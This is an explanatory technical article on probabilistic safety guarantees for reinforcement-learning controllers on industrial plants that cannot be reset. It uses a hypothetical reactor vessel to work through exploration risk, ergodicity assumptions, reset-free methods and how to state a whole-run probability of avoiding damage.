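# Probabilistic safety guarantees for reinforcement learning on plants that cannot be reset

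## Learning by trial and error on a plant that cannot be restarted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to control a system by trying actions and observing the results. Programs trained this way have beaten champions at several games. Engineers would like to use the same method on physical equipment such as reactor vessels, distillation columns, chilled-water systems and fusion devices, where a better controller saves energy or makes more product. But an error during learning can wreck the equipment. A probabilistic safety guarantee is a proven lower bound on the probability that the equipment stays within stated limits while the agent learns, for example 99% over a month. Every such bound depends on assumptions about the equipment and about what the agent may try.

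### A vessel and a decision every five minutes

The plant is the physical system under control. A hypothetical example is a single reactor vessel in which a chemical reaction gives off heat. Coolant runs through a jacket around the vessel, and every five minutes a controller chooses the coolant flow and the feed of raw material. The temperature must stay below a limit. The five-minute interval is realistic. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) reports that agents in live cooling facilities receive information at intervals such as five minutes or an hour. At this interval, the controller makes 288 decisions a day, 8,640 in 30 days and 105,120 in a year.

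The state consists of the properties of the vessel that affect what happens next, here mainly its temperature and the concentration of the reactants. An action is one setting of coolant and feed. After each action, the agent receives a reward, a number that increases with the amount of product and decreases with wasted energy or drift from the target. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes.

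The same action does not always have the same effect. In a teaching example from *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025), a high coolant flow moves a process from medium to low temperature with 90% probability and leaves it at medium with 10% probability. The outcome varies because of a disturbance, a random influence on the plant that the controller does not set. Feed temperature is a typical disturbance. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a stirred-tank reactor whose feed temperature fluctuates around 66 with a standard deviation of just under 3.

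Put together, these pieces form a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a), the probability p(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The agent looks for the policy with the largest expected value of

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the plant reached that state. For a vessel, this holds only if the state includes factors such as wear, because an old vessel and a new one at the same temperature may respond differently.

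If the probabilities p were known exactly, the best policy could in principle be computed without touching the plant. Reinforcement learning is used when they are not known. The agent records its actions and their results, and uses these records to estimate how much reward each action brings in the long run. It has little basis for an estimate until it has tried the action or a similar one, so it needs exploration, which means trying actions with uncertain effects in order to learn from them. A common method is to take a random action with a probability that starts high and is later lowered, and otherwise to take the action that looks best so far. Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020) used this method on simulated chemical processes in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*. On a real vessel, a random action could set the feed to full and nearly shut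 off the coolant.

### What failure costs in a game

Most of the well-known successes of reinforcement learning rely on episodes. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, after which an outside intervention resets the system to its starting state, whatever state it has reached. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) treated one game of the video game Dota 2 as one episode, about 45 minutes of play and 20,000 steps. The chess program AlphaZero began with random moves and played 44 million training games in nine hours, or roughly 1,360 a second (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Even a disastrous loss in one of these games cost nothing beyond the electricity. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement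 learning* (2020) lists "no consequences for bad action choices" among the features that distinguish a perfect simulation from a live system.

At one decision every five minutes, a single episode with as many steps as a Dota 2 game would take 69 days on the vessel. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) reports that most algorithms need millions of interactions, and one million would take the vessel nine and a half years. The driving simulators described in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) run at hundreds of thousands of steps per second, so in about a second they complete as many steps as the vessel does in a year.

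The need for resets is a more serious problem than slowness. The usual experimental set-up provides a reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, according to *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021). If each reset meant replacing the vessel, resetting that often would use up between 9 and 86 vessels in 30 days.

### Three things "no reset" can mean

Roboticists have studied learning without resets for years, but their results may not all apply to a plant that cannot be restarted. "Learning without resets" covers three different situations: a reset may be possible but take a lot of effort, the agent may have to return to a starting state on its own, or failure may be permanent.

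In a robotics laboratory a reset usually exists. Someone walks over and puts the block back on the table. Sharma and colleagues describe this with a small change to the transition probabilities:

p̃(s′ | s, a) = (1 − ε) p(s′ | s, a) + ε ρ(s′)

Here ρ is the distribution of starting states and ε is the chance per step that somebody intervenes, so interventions come every 1/ε steps on average. Ordinary experiments have ε between 0.001 and 0.01. The paper describes one intervention every few hours or days as reasonable to arrange for a robot, and that rate corresponds to ε between 0.000001 and 0.00001.

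Performance can collapse as resets become rarer. *CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained two large robot-control models in simulation to pick up and place objects. Both models succeeded in 65% of trials with a reset every 80 steps, but in 37% and 25% with a reset every 320 steps, and in 0% and 2% with a reset every 2,560 steps. Objects gradually scattered out of the arm's reach, which left the models nothing to learn from. A scripted check that triggered a reset whenever this happened raised one model's success rate from 14% to 64%. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) trained an agent to recognise such situations and call a person, and on difficult manipulation tasks it needed only around 100 interventions in 3 million steps. These are good results for settings where a person is available and able to restore the scene.

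If nobody is available to reset the system, the agent must return it to the start by itself. *Leave no Trace* (2017) gives the agent a second policy for doing this, so that the main policy can try again. In a simulated ball-and-cup task, the agent learned to catch the ball without outside resets only when it had this second policy. An agent can return unaided only if a way back exists from wherever it has gone, a condition closely related to ergodicity. Xie and colleagues note that most work on learning without resets assumes such a way back. *Leave no Trace* is an exception. Its agent checks whether it has returned and calls for an outside reset if it has not, so someone must still be available to provide one. Learning to return can also fail in practice. Wu and colleagues tried two learned ways of restoring the scene. One did as poorly as plain periodic resets and the other failed on every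 task, partly because the robot could get irretrievably stuck while practising the restoration.

Even research on learning without resets tends to keep some of them. Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, removed timed resets, and in most runs a simulated arm then failed to learn a simple reaching task or learned it far more slowly. They kept the resets that follow a fall, because learning without those is much harder, "if not impossible", with the existing reward functions. When they let a simulated one-legged hopper learn in one continuous stream, the highest average reward came from diving forward, falling over and starting again upright. Part of their fix was a penalty of 500 for each fall, which works because the hopper can fall and then learn from the penalty.

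The third meaning applies to the vessel. If the wall cracks, the run is over, and neither the agent nor an operator can restore the vessel. In the formula above, ε is zero, and p gives no way back from some states either.

An irrecoverable state is one from which no available action leads back to normal operation. A robot arm bolted to a table is in such a state when its block falls on the floor, though a person can pick the block up. Xie and colleagues accept that their agent will inevitably enter some irrecoverable states during exploration, because it starts out not knowing where they are. This is only a nuisance when a person is there to help, but if the plant is a vessel that cannot be replaced, one visit ends the experiment, and a penalty, reset check or call for help after the visit is too late.

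### Operating limit and damage limit

Even when failure is permanent, a controller can sometimes recover if it acts before the plant is damaged. The damage limit is the bound beyond which the plant is harmed and cannot return to normal operation by itself. The operating limit is a bound on a measured quantity that the controller must respect, set with a margin before the damage limit. If the vessel's operating limit is 150 °C and its damage limit is 170 °C, then at 155 °C it is too hot but unharmed, and a controller that opens the coolant fully may still cool it. Most methods that offer a safety guarantee rely on recovering before damage, and none of them can recover the plant afterwards.

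The 20 degrees leave room for the temperature to keep climbing before cooling stops it. Suppose the temperature can climb by at most 1 °C a minute, and full cooling takes ten minutes to stop a climb. The controller reads 149 °C and takes no special action. Five minutes later the vessel may be at 154 °C. The controller then opens the coolant fully, and the temperature climbs by at most another 10 degrees, to 164 °C. That leaves at least 6 degrees for faulty sensors and other unexpected problems.

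A vessel at 162 °C and climbing at the full rate, however, will reach 172 °C whatever the controller does. It is already in an irrecoverable state, although nothing has broken and its temperature is still 8 degrees below the damage limit. A controller that responds only when the temperature reaches the damage limit therefore acts too late.

Pan and colleagues propose a way to compute a margin. For each limit, a neural network predicts g, the worst violation that will occur now or at any later step if the agent takes a given action. If g ≤ 0, the limit is predicted to hold throughout. Their agent accepts only actions with g + b ≤ 0, where b is a positive number called a "backoff". They choose b by simulating many runs, counting how often a limit is broken, and adjusting b until the limits hold with the desired probability. Somebody still has to specify where damage begins from knowledge of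 the vessel, and the backoff is reliable only if the simulation is accurate.

If the reaction runs faster when hot, each degree of safety margin reduces output, so an agent that maximises reward will run the plant close to its operating limit.

### Why a simulator does not settle the matter

Process plants typically need their limits to hold at every step, during both training and later use, as Bloor and colleagues point out. The obvious solution is to train the agent in simulation, where breaking those limits damages no equipment. Pan and colleagues recommend starting this way because learning from scratch on an industrial plant would take prohibitive amounts of data. They then move the policy to the real plant, where it continues to learn. Simulation removes the worst early mistakes, and there is little objection to it as a first stage.

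The difficulty is that the simulator differs from the vessel. In their survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) observe that no simulator is perfect and that a policy can score highly in one by exploiting its errors. If the simulated coolant valve responds at once and the real one takes a minute, the agent may learn to run close to the temperature limit and cool at the last moment, which works only in the simulator.

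Many plants have no good simulator. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that one rarely exists for real systems, and *HOFLON* (2025) still lists realistic simulation among the major challenges for process plants. Chervonyi and colleagues built a simulator for a large cooling facility. Their equation for the power a chiller draws followed the trend in the real data, but a precise match required tuning four coefficients to measurements. Such measurements come from normal operation, because nobody drives a vessel to its damage limit to collect data. The simulator is therefore likely to be least reliable near that limit, the region that matters most for safety.

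Aljalbout and colleagues argue that a simulator need not be exact, as long as the policy tolerates the differences. Drones with policies trained in simulation have beaten human champions in races, which supports the argument, but a racing team can replace a drone it loses. Aljalbout and colleagues also measure successful transfer by the gap in expected total reward between simulation and reality, which can be small even if the policy occasionally causes a catastrophe. If a normal run earns 100 and a run that destroys the vessel earns 0, one destroyed vessel in 10,000 runs lowers the average by only 0.01.

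The plant itself also changes as catalysts lose activity, deposits build up on cooling surfaces and valves wear. Aljalbout and colleagues list wear and tear among the effects that simulators typically leave out, and Bloor and colleagues warn that historical data no longer describe equipment after it has degraded. Suppose ageing raises the vessel's fastest possible temperature climb from 1 °C to 1.5 °C a minute. With the same policy and operating limit, the sequence that began at 149 °C and peaked at 164 °C would then peak at 171.5 °C, past the damage limit.

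Keeping up with such changes means learning from the plant. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* proposes collecting process data after deployment and using them to fine-tune the policy. If the fine-tuning involves trying new actions, it brings back the risk of exploration, now on the real equipment. Forbidding new actions avoids that risk but slows learning because, as Chervonyi and colleagues note, cautious operation yields data with little variation. A vessel that spends a year between 140 °C and 145 °C produces 105,120 records, but hardly any of them help to predict its behavior at 155 °C.

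## Why ordinary exploration eventually breaks a plant

More varied data require more exploration. Suppose the vessel's agent takes a random action 5% of the time, and one random action in 1,000 puts the vessel into an irrecoverable state. The chance of losing the vessel is then 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 at each step, or one in 20,000, and the chance of surviving n steps is

(1 − 0.00005)ⁿ

The probability that the agent has not lost the vessel is about 65% after the 8,640 steps of a 30-day month and about 0.5% after the 105,120 steps of a year. Out of many such vessels, half would be lost within 48 days.

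Exploring less over time lowers the risk of losing the vessel, but it also slows learning. If the share of random actions starts at 5% and halves every week, the agent takes about 200 random actions in total and has an 18% chance of losing the vessel. But from the eighth week on it takes less than one random action a week, so it has almost stopped learning by the time the cooling surfaces begin to foul. An agent that keeps exploring forever, even at a falling rate, can avoid the certainty of eventually losing the vessel only if the expected total number of random actions is finite.

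The rate of one in 1,000 is invented, and on a real vessel the fatal actions would cluster in the hot states. A lower rate mostly delays the loss. At one in 100,000, the chance of loss is 5% over one year and 65% over twenty years, a normal age for process equipment.

### The assumption that mistakes can be undone

Theorists usually avoid this arithmetic by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that some policy can take the agent from any state to any other, so no state is irrecoverable. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, observe that almost all exploration methods rely on this assumption, and that the people who proposed those methods present it as a harmless technical condition although it rarely holds in practical problems.

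UCRL2, an algorithm by Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, illustrates how a proof uses the assumption. UCRL2 counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state, and uses these counts to derive ranges of plausible rewards and transition probabilities. It then picks the most favourable model within those ranges and follows the best policy for that model. The agent either receives high rewards or, if the model was too optimistic, soon collects data that refute it.

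The proof bounds the agent's regret, which is the reward it misses compared with the best policy. Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, identifies the step at the heart of the analysis:

max u(s) − min u(s′) ≤ r_max · D

Here u(s) is the most reward the agent can expect from state s over a given number of steps in the optimistic description, and r_max is the largest reward for one step. The diameter D of the true environment is the longest expected travel time from any state to any other, using the quickest policy for each pair. The inequality holds because an agent in the worst state can reach the best one in at most D steps on average, losing at most r_max at each. If the slowest trip between two normal states of the vessel takes 50 steps, a mistake loses at most 50 steps of full production, or about four hours. With the loss from each mistake limited, total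 regret grows roughly with the square root of time, and the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

If the states include one where the wall is cracked, D becomes infinite, because no policy leads back from it. The inequality then puts no limit on the loss from a mistake. The algorithm still gives optimistic estimates to actions it has rarely tried, so it steers the agent towards them, including the ones that crack the wall.

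Engineers don't need full ergodicity. Dai points out that some irreversible changes, such as mixing cream into coffee, are harmless, and proposes a definition based on reward. An environment is recoverable if the highest long-run average reward the agent can still achieve is the same from every state. A catalyst that settles permanently in its first hours of use may meet this condition, but a cracked wall does not. In an irrecoverable environment, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than time, because one early misstep may reduce reward by a fixed amount at every later step.

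### When the average favours the dangerous route

Even an agent that knows every risk exactly may choose to take it. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, give the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, where each trip carries a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The average reward per trip is about 89 points on the direct route and 80 on the safe one.

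Over many trips, however, the safe route is better. A robot that always takes the direct route has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips, and earns an average of 8,910 points before it is destroyed. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning. The usual discounted objective does not always favor the safe route. With a discount factor γ applied to each trip, the direct route is worth 89.1 / (1 − 0.99γ) and the safe route 80 / (1 − γ), so the direct route wins whenever γ is below about 0.92. An engineer who picks a low discount factor to make learning easier may end up with an agent that risks losing the plant for higher short-term reward.

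Baumann and colleagues call such rewards non-ergodic, by which they mean that the average over many runs at one moment differs from the average over time within a single endless run. States from which the agent cannot recover are one of several causes of this difference, which matters to the owner of one vessel because they have only the single run.

The paper reviews three ways to make an agent optimize for the outcome of a single run: transforming the accumulated reward before learning from it, adding the long-run growth rate to the objective, and making the agent face the same choice many times within one training episode. Researchers have so far applied them only to fairly simple tasks, such as a simulated lunar lander, and there is no principled measure of how non-ergodic a given problem is. Even with a better objective, the agent would still have to find out which untried actions are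 fatal, just as a robot trained to avoid crowds would still have to find out which streets are crowded.

### Being able to return when recalled

Moldovan and Abbeel require the agent to preserve ergodicity instead of assuming it. Their example is a helicopter learning to fly, which should be able to land safely whenever someone ends the experiment. Requiring this with certainty would forbid nearly everything, because there is always a tiny chance of a fatal run of bad luck. They therefore require it with a probability δ that the user chooses.

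The agent starts from a home state s₀ and follows an outbound policy. At a random time T somebody recalls it, in whatever state S_T it has reached. The agent does not know the true transition probabilities P and holds a belief about them, meaning a probability distribution over possible values of P. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a single return policy for which

E[ Pr(reach s₀ | start from S_T, follow the return policy, dynamics P) ] ≥ δ

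The expectation is over the belief about P and the states the agent may be in when it is recalled. Recall happens with probability 1 − γ at each step. With γ = 0.999, the value in their larger experiment, it happens after 1,000 steps on average, or three and a half days on the vessel.

Moldovan and Abbeel construct counterexamples to three simpler definitions of safety. One of these definitions lists the safe states and actions and forbids the rest. In the counterexample to it, one policy passes through a certain state and gets home with probability 0.8, while another takes the same first action into the same state and always ends in a trap. Risk also depends on how often the agent visits a state. If each brief excursion to 160 °C has a 1% chance of cracking the vessel's wall, the wall has a 99% chance of surviving one excursion but a 37% chance of surviving a hundred, so labeling 160 °C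 as safe or unsafe makes little sense.

The agent must also be able to tell which actions lead back to safety. Suppose an overheated vessel has two unlabelled valves, one that restores the coolant and one that shuts it off permanently. One of them is safe to turn, but the agent can only guess which. The definition therefore requires a single return policy that works across the whole belief.

Planning with average probabilities is the subtlest of the three errors. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the emergency valve always works and a 10% chance that it is stuck for good. The probability of ever opening it is then 90%, however many times the agent tries. The average model treats each attempt as a fresh 90% chance, so an agent that keeps trying appears certain to succeed eventually.

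Under the correct definition, deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof translates a standard logic puzzle, in which one must make a long formula true by choosing which of its variables are true, into the problem of returning home. To return, the agent must pass through states that represent the variables, and it can leave each state only if its variable is true. Deciding whether the agent has any chance of returning then amounts to solving the puzzle.

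Moldovan and Abbeel get around this by computing a lower bound on the probability of return. They plan with the average probabilities p after all, but add a correction to the reward at every step:

σ(s, a) = Σ E[ min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)) ], summed over the next states s′

The correction is zero where the agent knows the dynamics exactly and negative where it does not. The corrected total provably never exceeds the true expected total, provided that the true total always lies between 0 and 1, as a probability of return does. For the valve, p = 0.9 and σ = −2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.18. The corrected probability v of getting home satisfies v = −0.18 + 0.9 + 0.1v, which gives v = 0.8. The true probability is 90% and the uncorrected average model gave 100%, so the bound is cautious and doubles the risk of failure from 10% to 20%.

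Two ordinary planning problems remain, and linear programming can solve both. The algorithm first finds the return policy with the highest corrected probability of getting home from each state. It then finds the outbound policy that collects the most reward and new information while keeping the corrected probability of return at δ or above. After every step, the algorithm updates the belief and plans again, taking the current state as the new home. Each plan therefore gets a new risk allowance of 1 − δ, so a δ of 0.98 does not mean a 98% chance of surviving the whole run.

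In the first experiment, the agent explored grids whose squares had random heights from 1 to 5. It could drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time, and it saw only the squares next to it. A conventional explorer based on the R-MAX algorithm, which rewards visits to unknown places, soon dropped into pits it could not leave. In randomly generated grids, the safe explorer uncovered a larger share of the squares than conventional explorers did.

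The second experiment simulated a rover for 15,000 steps on a real 2 km by 1 km patch of Mars, divided into 5,000 squares. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. It began with a height map made from orbit and took more exact measurements of nearby terrain as it moved.

| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain (entropy) | Planning time per step |
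|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so the rover learned more than twice as much under even the strictest of the three settings. With a constraint of 0.98 computed from the average probabilities, without the correction, it did as badly as with no constraint. These results come from one patch of simulated terrain, but they suggest that safety does not always slow learning, because an agent that avoids traps has more time to explore where traps are common.

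Ten seconds of planning fits easily into the vessel's five-minute interval, but the vessel has too many states for the method. Ten measured quantities with 100 levels each would give 10²⁰ combinations, compared with the rover's 5,000, and *Leave no Trace* describes the method as limited to small problems with discrete states. The rover could also look at a slope before driving down it, whereas no measurement taken at 145 °C shows how the vessel will behave at 155 °C. Someone must therefore supply a belief about how behavior at the two temperatures is related, and the reliability of δ depends on that belief.

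Dai objects that requiring such detailed prior knowledge seems to contradict the purpose of learning, and that the resulting caution is excessive. But Dai accepts that the approach suits cases where errors are impossible to recover from, and the vessel is such a case.

### An agent that must become optimal has to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, under fairly general premises, even a cleverer agent cannot explore thoroughly and still survive.

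The analysis assumes that the environment is never reset and that the agent cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. An environment is computable if a computer program could calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy. This includes environments that change over time, depend on their entire history, or contain traps.

The agent must also be asymptotically optimal, meaning that in every computable environment, the difference between the value of its policy and the best value still achievable from its current position goes to zero with probability 1. This requirement is weak because it ignores all earlier losses. An agent in a trap where every action earns nothing is already optimal, because it can do no better from there. A slightly weaker result holds for a still weaker version of the requirement, in which the difference only has to go to zero on average over time.

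The remaining premise, the "No Heaven Assumption", is that in the true environment, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, no sequence of actions leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. An agent that had secured such rewards could reasonably stop exploring.

These premises imply that the agent must try everything. Suppose it has shut off the coolant for an hour five times, with poor results. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives maximal rewards forever after the sixth shutdown. If this were the true environment, an agent that never tried a sixth time would miss those rewards for good, so it would not be optimal there. Because the agent has to be optimal in every computable environment, it must try again, and the same argument applies after the sixth failure and every later one. The proof extends this to computable courses of action of any length,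 showing that the agent carries out each one infinitely often in any recognisable situation that keeps coming up.

If a course of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. The only alternative to eventual destruction is that destruction becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent doesn't keep encountering any recognisable situation in which it would have even a small fixed chance of causing it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call such an agent incapacitated. Unlike the calculation for random exploration above, the theorem doesn't give a time for either outcome.

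An engineer can reject the premise that the agent must consider every computable environment. For example, an environment in which the sixth hour without coolant brings permanently high reward violates conservation of energy, so the engineer can rule it out in advance. The agent then has no reason to test such environments, and the proof fails at its main step. This approach is only as safe as the engineer's knowledge of the plant. If the engineer wrongly rules out a runaway reaction at 148 °C, the agent has no reason to be careful at that temperature.

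Another option is to stop requiring optimality. Cohen and colleagues show how a Bayesian agent, which weighs possible environments by their probability, may stop exploring. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing until an unknown step and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that the change never happens. Trying the uncertain action at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103, and further attempts are no longer worth the reward they forgo. Such an agent may never discover a better action. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a trusted mentor and aims to do at least as well as the mentor.

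Disputing the No Heaven Assumption is less useful, because few plants offer nearly maximal reward forever, and the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time try everything whether or not the assumption holds.

Being "incapacitated" would also be less serious on a plant than it sounds. The paper uses the word for advanced agents in the open world, where being unable to reach destruction implies a large loss of ability, and says that it does not suit a chess program. A vessel controller is closer to the chess program. If a separate device cuts the feed at 155 °C whatever the agent does, the agent loses very little ability that its owner would want it to have.

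### What reset-free methods assume

Methods for learning without resets take a more practical approach, and each relies on some form of reversibility. In *Leave no Trace*, the agent learns a return policy that takes it back to its starting state, and also uses that policy to veto actions. Before taking action a in state s, the agent checks Q_reset(s, a), the estimated value of switching to the return policy after that action. If the estimate is below a threshold, the return policy takes over instead. When the return policy earns 1 for getting back and 0 otherwise, Q_reset is the estimated probability of getting back. The test then resembles δ-safety, but uses a learned estimate instead of a bound computed from a belief.

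In simulation, these early aborts reduced the need for outside resets. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut outside resets by 78% without making the task take longer to solve. A simulated arm learned to push a puck to a goal as well as it did with ordinary training, but with half the outside resets. A simulated running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many as with ordinary training. Estimates from a single neural network proved unreliable, so the method trains 20 networks and, in its standard setting, aborts if any of them gives a value below the threshold.

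The method assumes that the agent can return from at least one of the states where it earns the maximum reward. It makes no assumption about where the traps are, so the agent has to learn that from experience. According to the paper, the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed an outside reset. For example, Q_reset would have no data on cracked vessels until a vessel cracked.

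Sharma and colleagues treat reversibility as a property of the environment, which they equate with ergodicity. In environments that lack it, the agent can call for outside help, but each call uses up part of a fixed budget, and training ends when the budget runs out. If the budget is too small to cover a new vessel, the first crack ends training. The framework describes this outcome correctly but offers no way to avoid it.

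Their benchmark also shows that these methods are still far from working without resets, even on reversible tasks. The best reset-free method inserted a peg into a hole in 2% of trials, compared with 100% for an agent reset after every attempt. The reset-free agents still received a reset every 100,000 to 400,000 steps, depending on the task, which on the vessel would mean a replacement every one to four years. Learning with few resets did clearly help policies handle unfamiliar starting positions in a tabletop task. Performance from those positions fell by 2% and 14% for two policies trained this way, compared with 37% for the policy trained with frequent resets.

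A proven bound on the number of resets does exist. Nguyen and Cheng (2023), in *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction*, divide learning into K episodes of H steps, each starting where the last one ended unless the agent needed a reset. They treat the problem as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other sets a penalty for resets, raising it as resets occur. If both players learn well enough, the agent's regret and its number of resets both grow more slowly than the number of episodes. For environments that a list of d features can describe linearly, the number of resets is, with high probability, at most of the order of

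√(d³ H⁴ K)

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The resets become rarer, but the bound allows them from the beginning. It is also very loose at the scale of a plant. With two features, one-day episodes of 288 steps and a year of operation, the expression comes to about 4.5 million resets, although at most 365 can occur. Its purpose is to establish a rate of growth, and it would be unfair to expect a usable number from it.

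The proof assumes that some policy can avoid resets from the starting state of every episode, including states the agent reaches through its own mistakes. Nguyen and Cheng explain why assuming this for only the first episode is not enough. The agent does not know the dynamics, so for any algorithm there is an environment where its likely first actions lead to a reset, which puts it in a state from which every action leads to another reset. The assumption, which in effect means that someone can always repair the damage, is reasonable in practice for a robot because the person who resets it will choose a position from which it can continue.

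Dai treats resetting as an action the agent can choose. The RESET action returns the system to a fixed starting state and gives no reward, and algorithms are compared by how often they use it. A modified version of UCRL2 gave promising preliminary results in simulation, but this approach also requires a system that can be reset.

More recent work has not removed the dependence. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) reports that reset-free methods in robotics commonly rely on learned ways of undoing a task, on tasks that set each other up, or on a planned sequence of exercises. *ReBound* (2026) applies reset-free learning to driving a real vehicle fast, and criticises the usual practice of treating a collision as the end of the run. Because the car drives on after a collision, that practice adds a penalty that is not in the reward function. On the vessel, treating a cracked wall as the end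 of the run would be accurate, because no reward follows it.

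## What a safety probability promises, and for how long

If the vessel cannot be reset, its owner can ask for at most a bound on the probability of damage. A supplier who calls a learning controller "99% safe" has not yet given that bound, because the figure could be an average over many months, a probability for each five-minute step or a probability for the whole month. It may also rest on a model of the vessel that could be wrong.

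### Limiting the average

Researchers on safe reinforcement learning often use the constrained Markov decision process. At each step the agent receives a cost c(s, a) as well as a reward, and it looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

E[ c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_T, a_T) ] ≤ d

where d is a budget chosen by the engineer. Suppose the cost is 1 for every step above the operating limit of 150 °C, and the budget is 10 steps a month. A vessel that spends 10 steps above the limit every month stays within the budget. So does a vessel that behaves perfectly for 863 months and then spends the whole of the 864th above the limit.

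Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a budget allows violations in every run as long as they are few enough, and consider it generally unsuitable for safety-critical uses. Bloor and colleagues likewise judge limits on expected values insufficient for most engineering systems. Such limits do suit harm that builds up gradually, such as wear on a valve.

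Averages are popular because they are easy to compute with, since an expected total is a sum of one term per step, which reinforcement learning algorithms already handle for rewards. Limiting the probability that the total exceeds the budget is harder, because that probability depends on the whole distribution of the total. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) restores a step-by-step calculation by having the agent also track its remaining budget, so it can act differently when it has three permitted steps left this month than when it has none.

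### One step or the whole month

A per-step guarantee bounds the probability of a violation at each time separately:

P(s_t is in the safe set) ≥ 1 − δ, for every step t

Bloor and colleagues use this form in their general statement of the process control problem. A whole-run guarantee covers all the steps together:

P(s₀, s₁, …, s_T are all in the safe set) ≥ 1 − ε

Suppose the vessel has a per-step guarantee of 99% for the operating limit over the 8,640 steps of a month. If the only possible cause of a violation is a temperature sensor that has a 1% chance of being faulty from the start, and a faulty sensor keeps the vessel too hot all month, then the violations all coincide. The probability of a month without any violation is 99%. If each step instead carries its own independent 1% risk, that probability is

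0.99⁸⁶⁴⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻³⁸

or about 2 in 10³⁸. Independence is not even the worst case. If a disturbance breaks the limit at exactly one step in every hundred, at a point in the cycle that nobody knows in advance, each step still has a 99% chance of being safe, but a violation during the month is certain.

The damage limit behaves differently, because a cracked vessel stays cracked. A vessel that is intact at step 8,640 was intact at every earlier step, so a 99% probability of being intact at the last step is already a whole-run guarantee of 99%. However, suppliers and researchers often mean something else by a per-step guarantee, namely that a vessel which is safe now has at least a 99% chance of being safe at the next step. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, work with a condition of this kind. If it holds in every safe state with tolerance δ,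 then

P(safe for H steps) ≥ (1 − δ)ᴴ

The proof multiplies together the probabilities of surviving each step, given survival so far. Each factor is at least 1 − δ, so the result does not require independent disturbances. With δ at 1%, the lower bound on the probability of surviving the month is again 2 in 10³⁸. The actual probability may be much higher, but the supplier guarantees only this bound.

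The owner of a plant that cannot recover from a failure therefore needs a whole-run guarantee on the damage limit over a stated period. An expected cost can express the same guarantee if the cost is 1 at the moment of damage and 0 at every other time, because the expected total then equals the probability of damage.

### Dividing the allowance among the steps

Engineers often build a whole-run guarantee out of per-step ones. The simplest way is the union bound. Let N be the number of steps in the month at which the vessel breaks the limit. N is at least 1 in any month with a violation and 0 in any other month, so the probability of a violation cannot exceed the expected value of N. That expected value is the sum of the probabilities for the individual steps:

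P(at least one violation) ≤ P(violation at step 1) + P(violation at step 2) + … + P(violation at step 8,640)

This holds however the violations depend on each other. To get 99.9% for the month, the engineer can divide the allowance of 0.001 equally among the steps, which gives

δ = 0.001 / 8,640 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷

or about 1.2 in 10 million. The product formula of Mestres and colleagues gives δ = 1 − 0.999^(1/8,640), which is larger by only about 0.05%. At this tolerance the vessel would break the limit at one step in 82 years on average.

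The union bound also shows how a constrained Markov decision process can provide a whole-run guarantee. If the budget for the expected number of violations is 0.001 a month instead of 10, at least 99.9% of months have no violation. This budget is stricter than necessary when violations come in bunches. If the vessel stays too hot for an hour each time it overheats, each incident counts as 12 violations, so the budget allows about one incident in 12,000 months, although the owner asked for one in 1,000.

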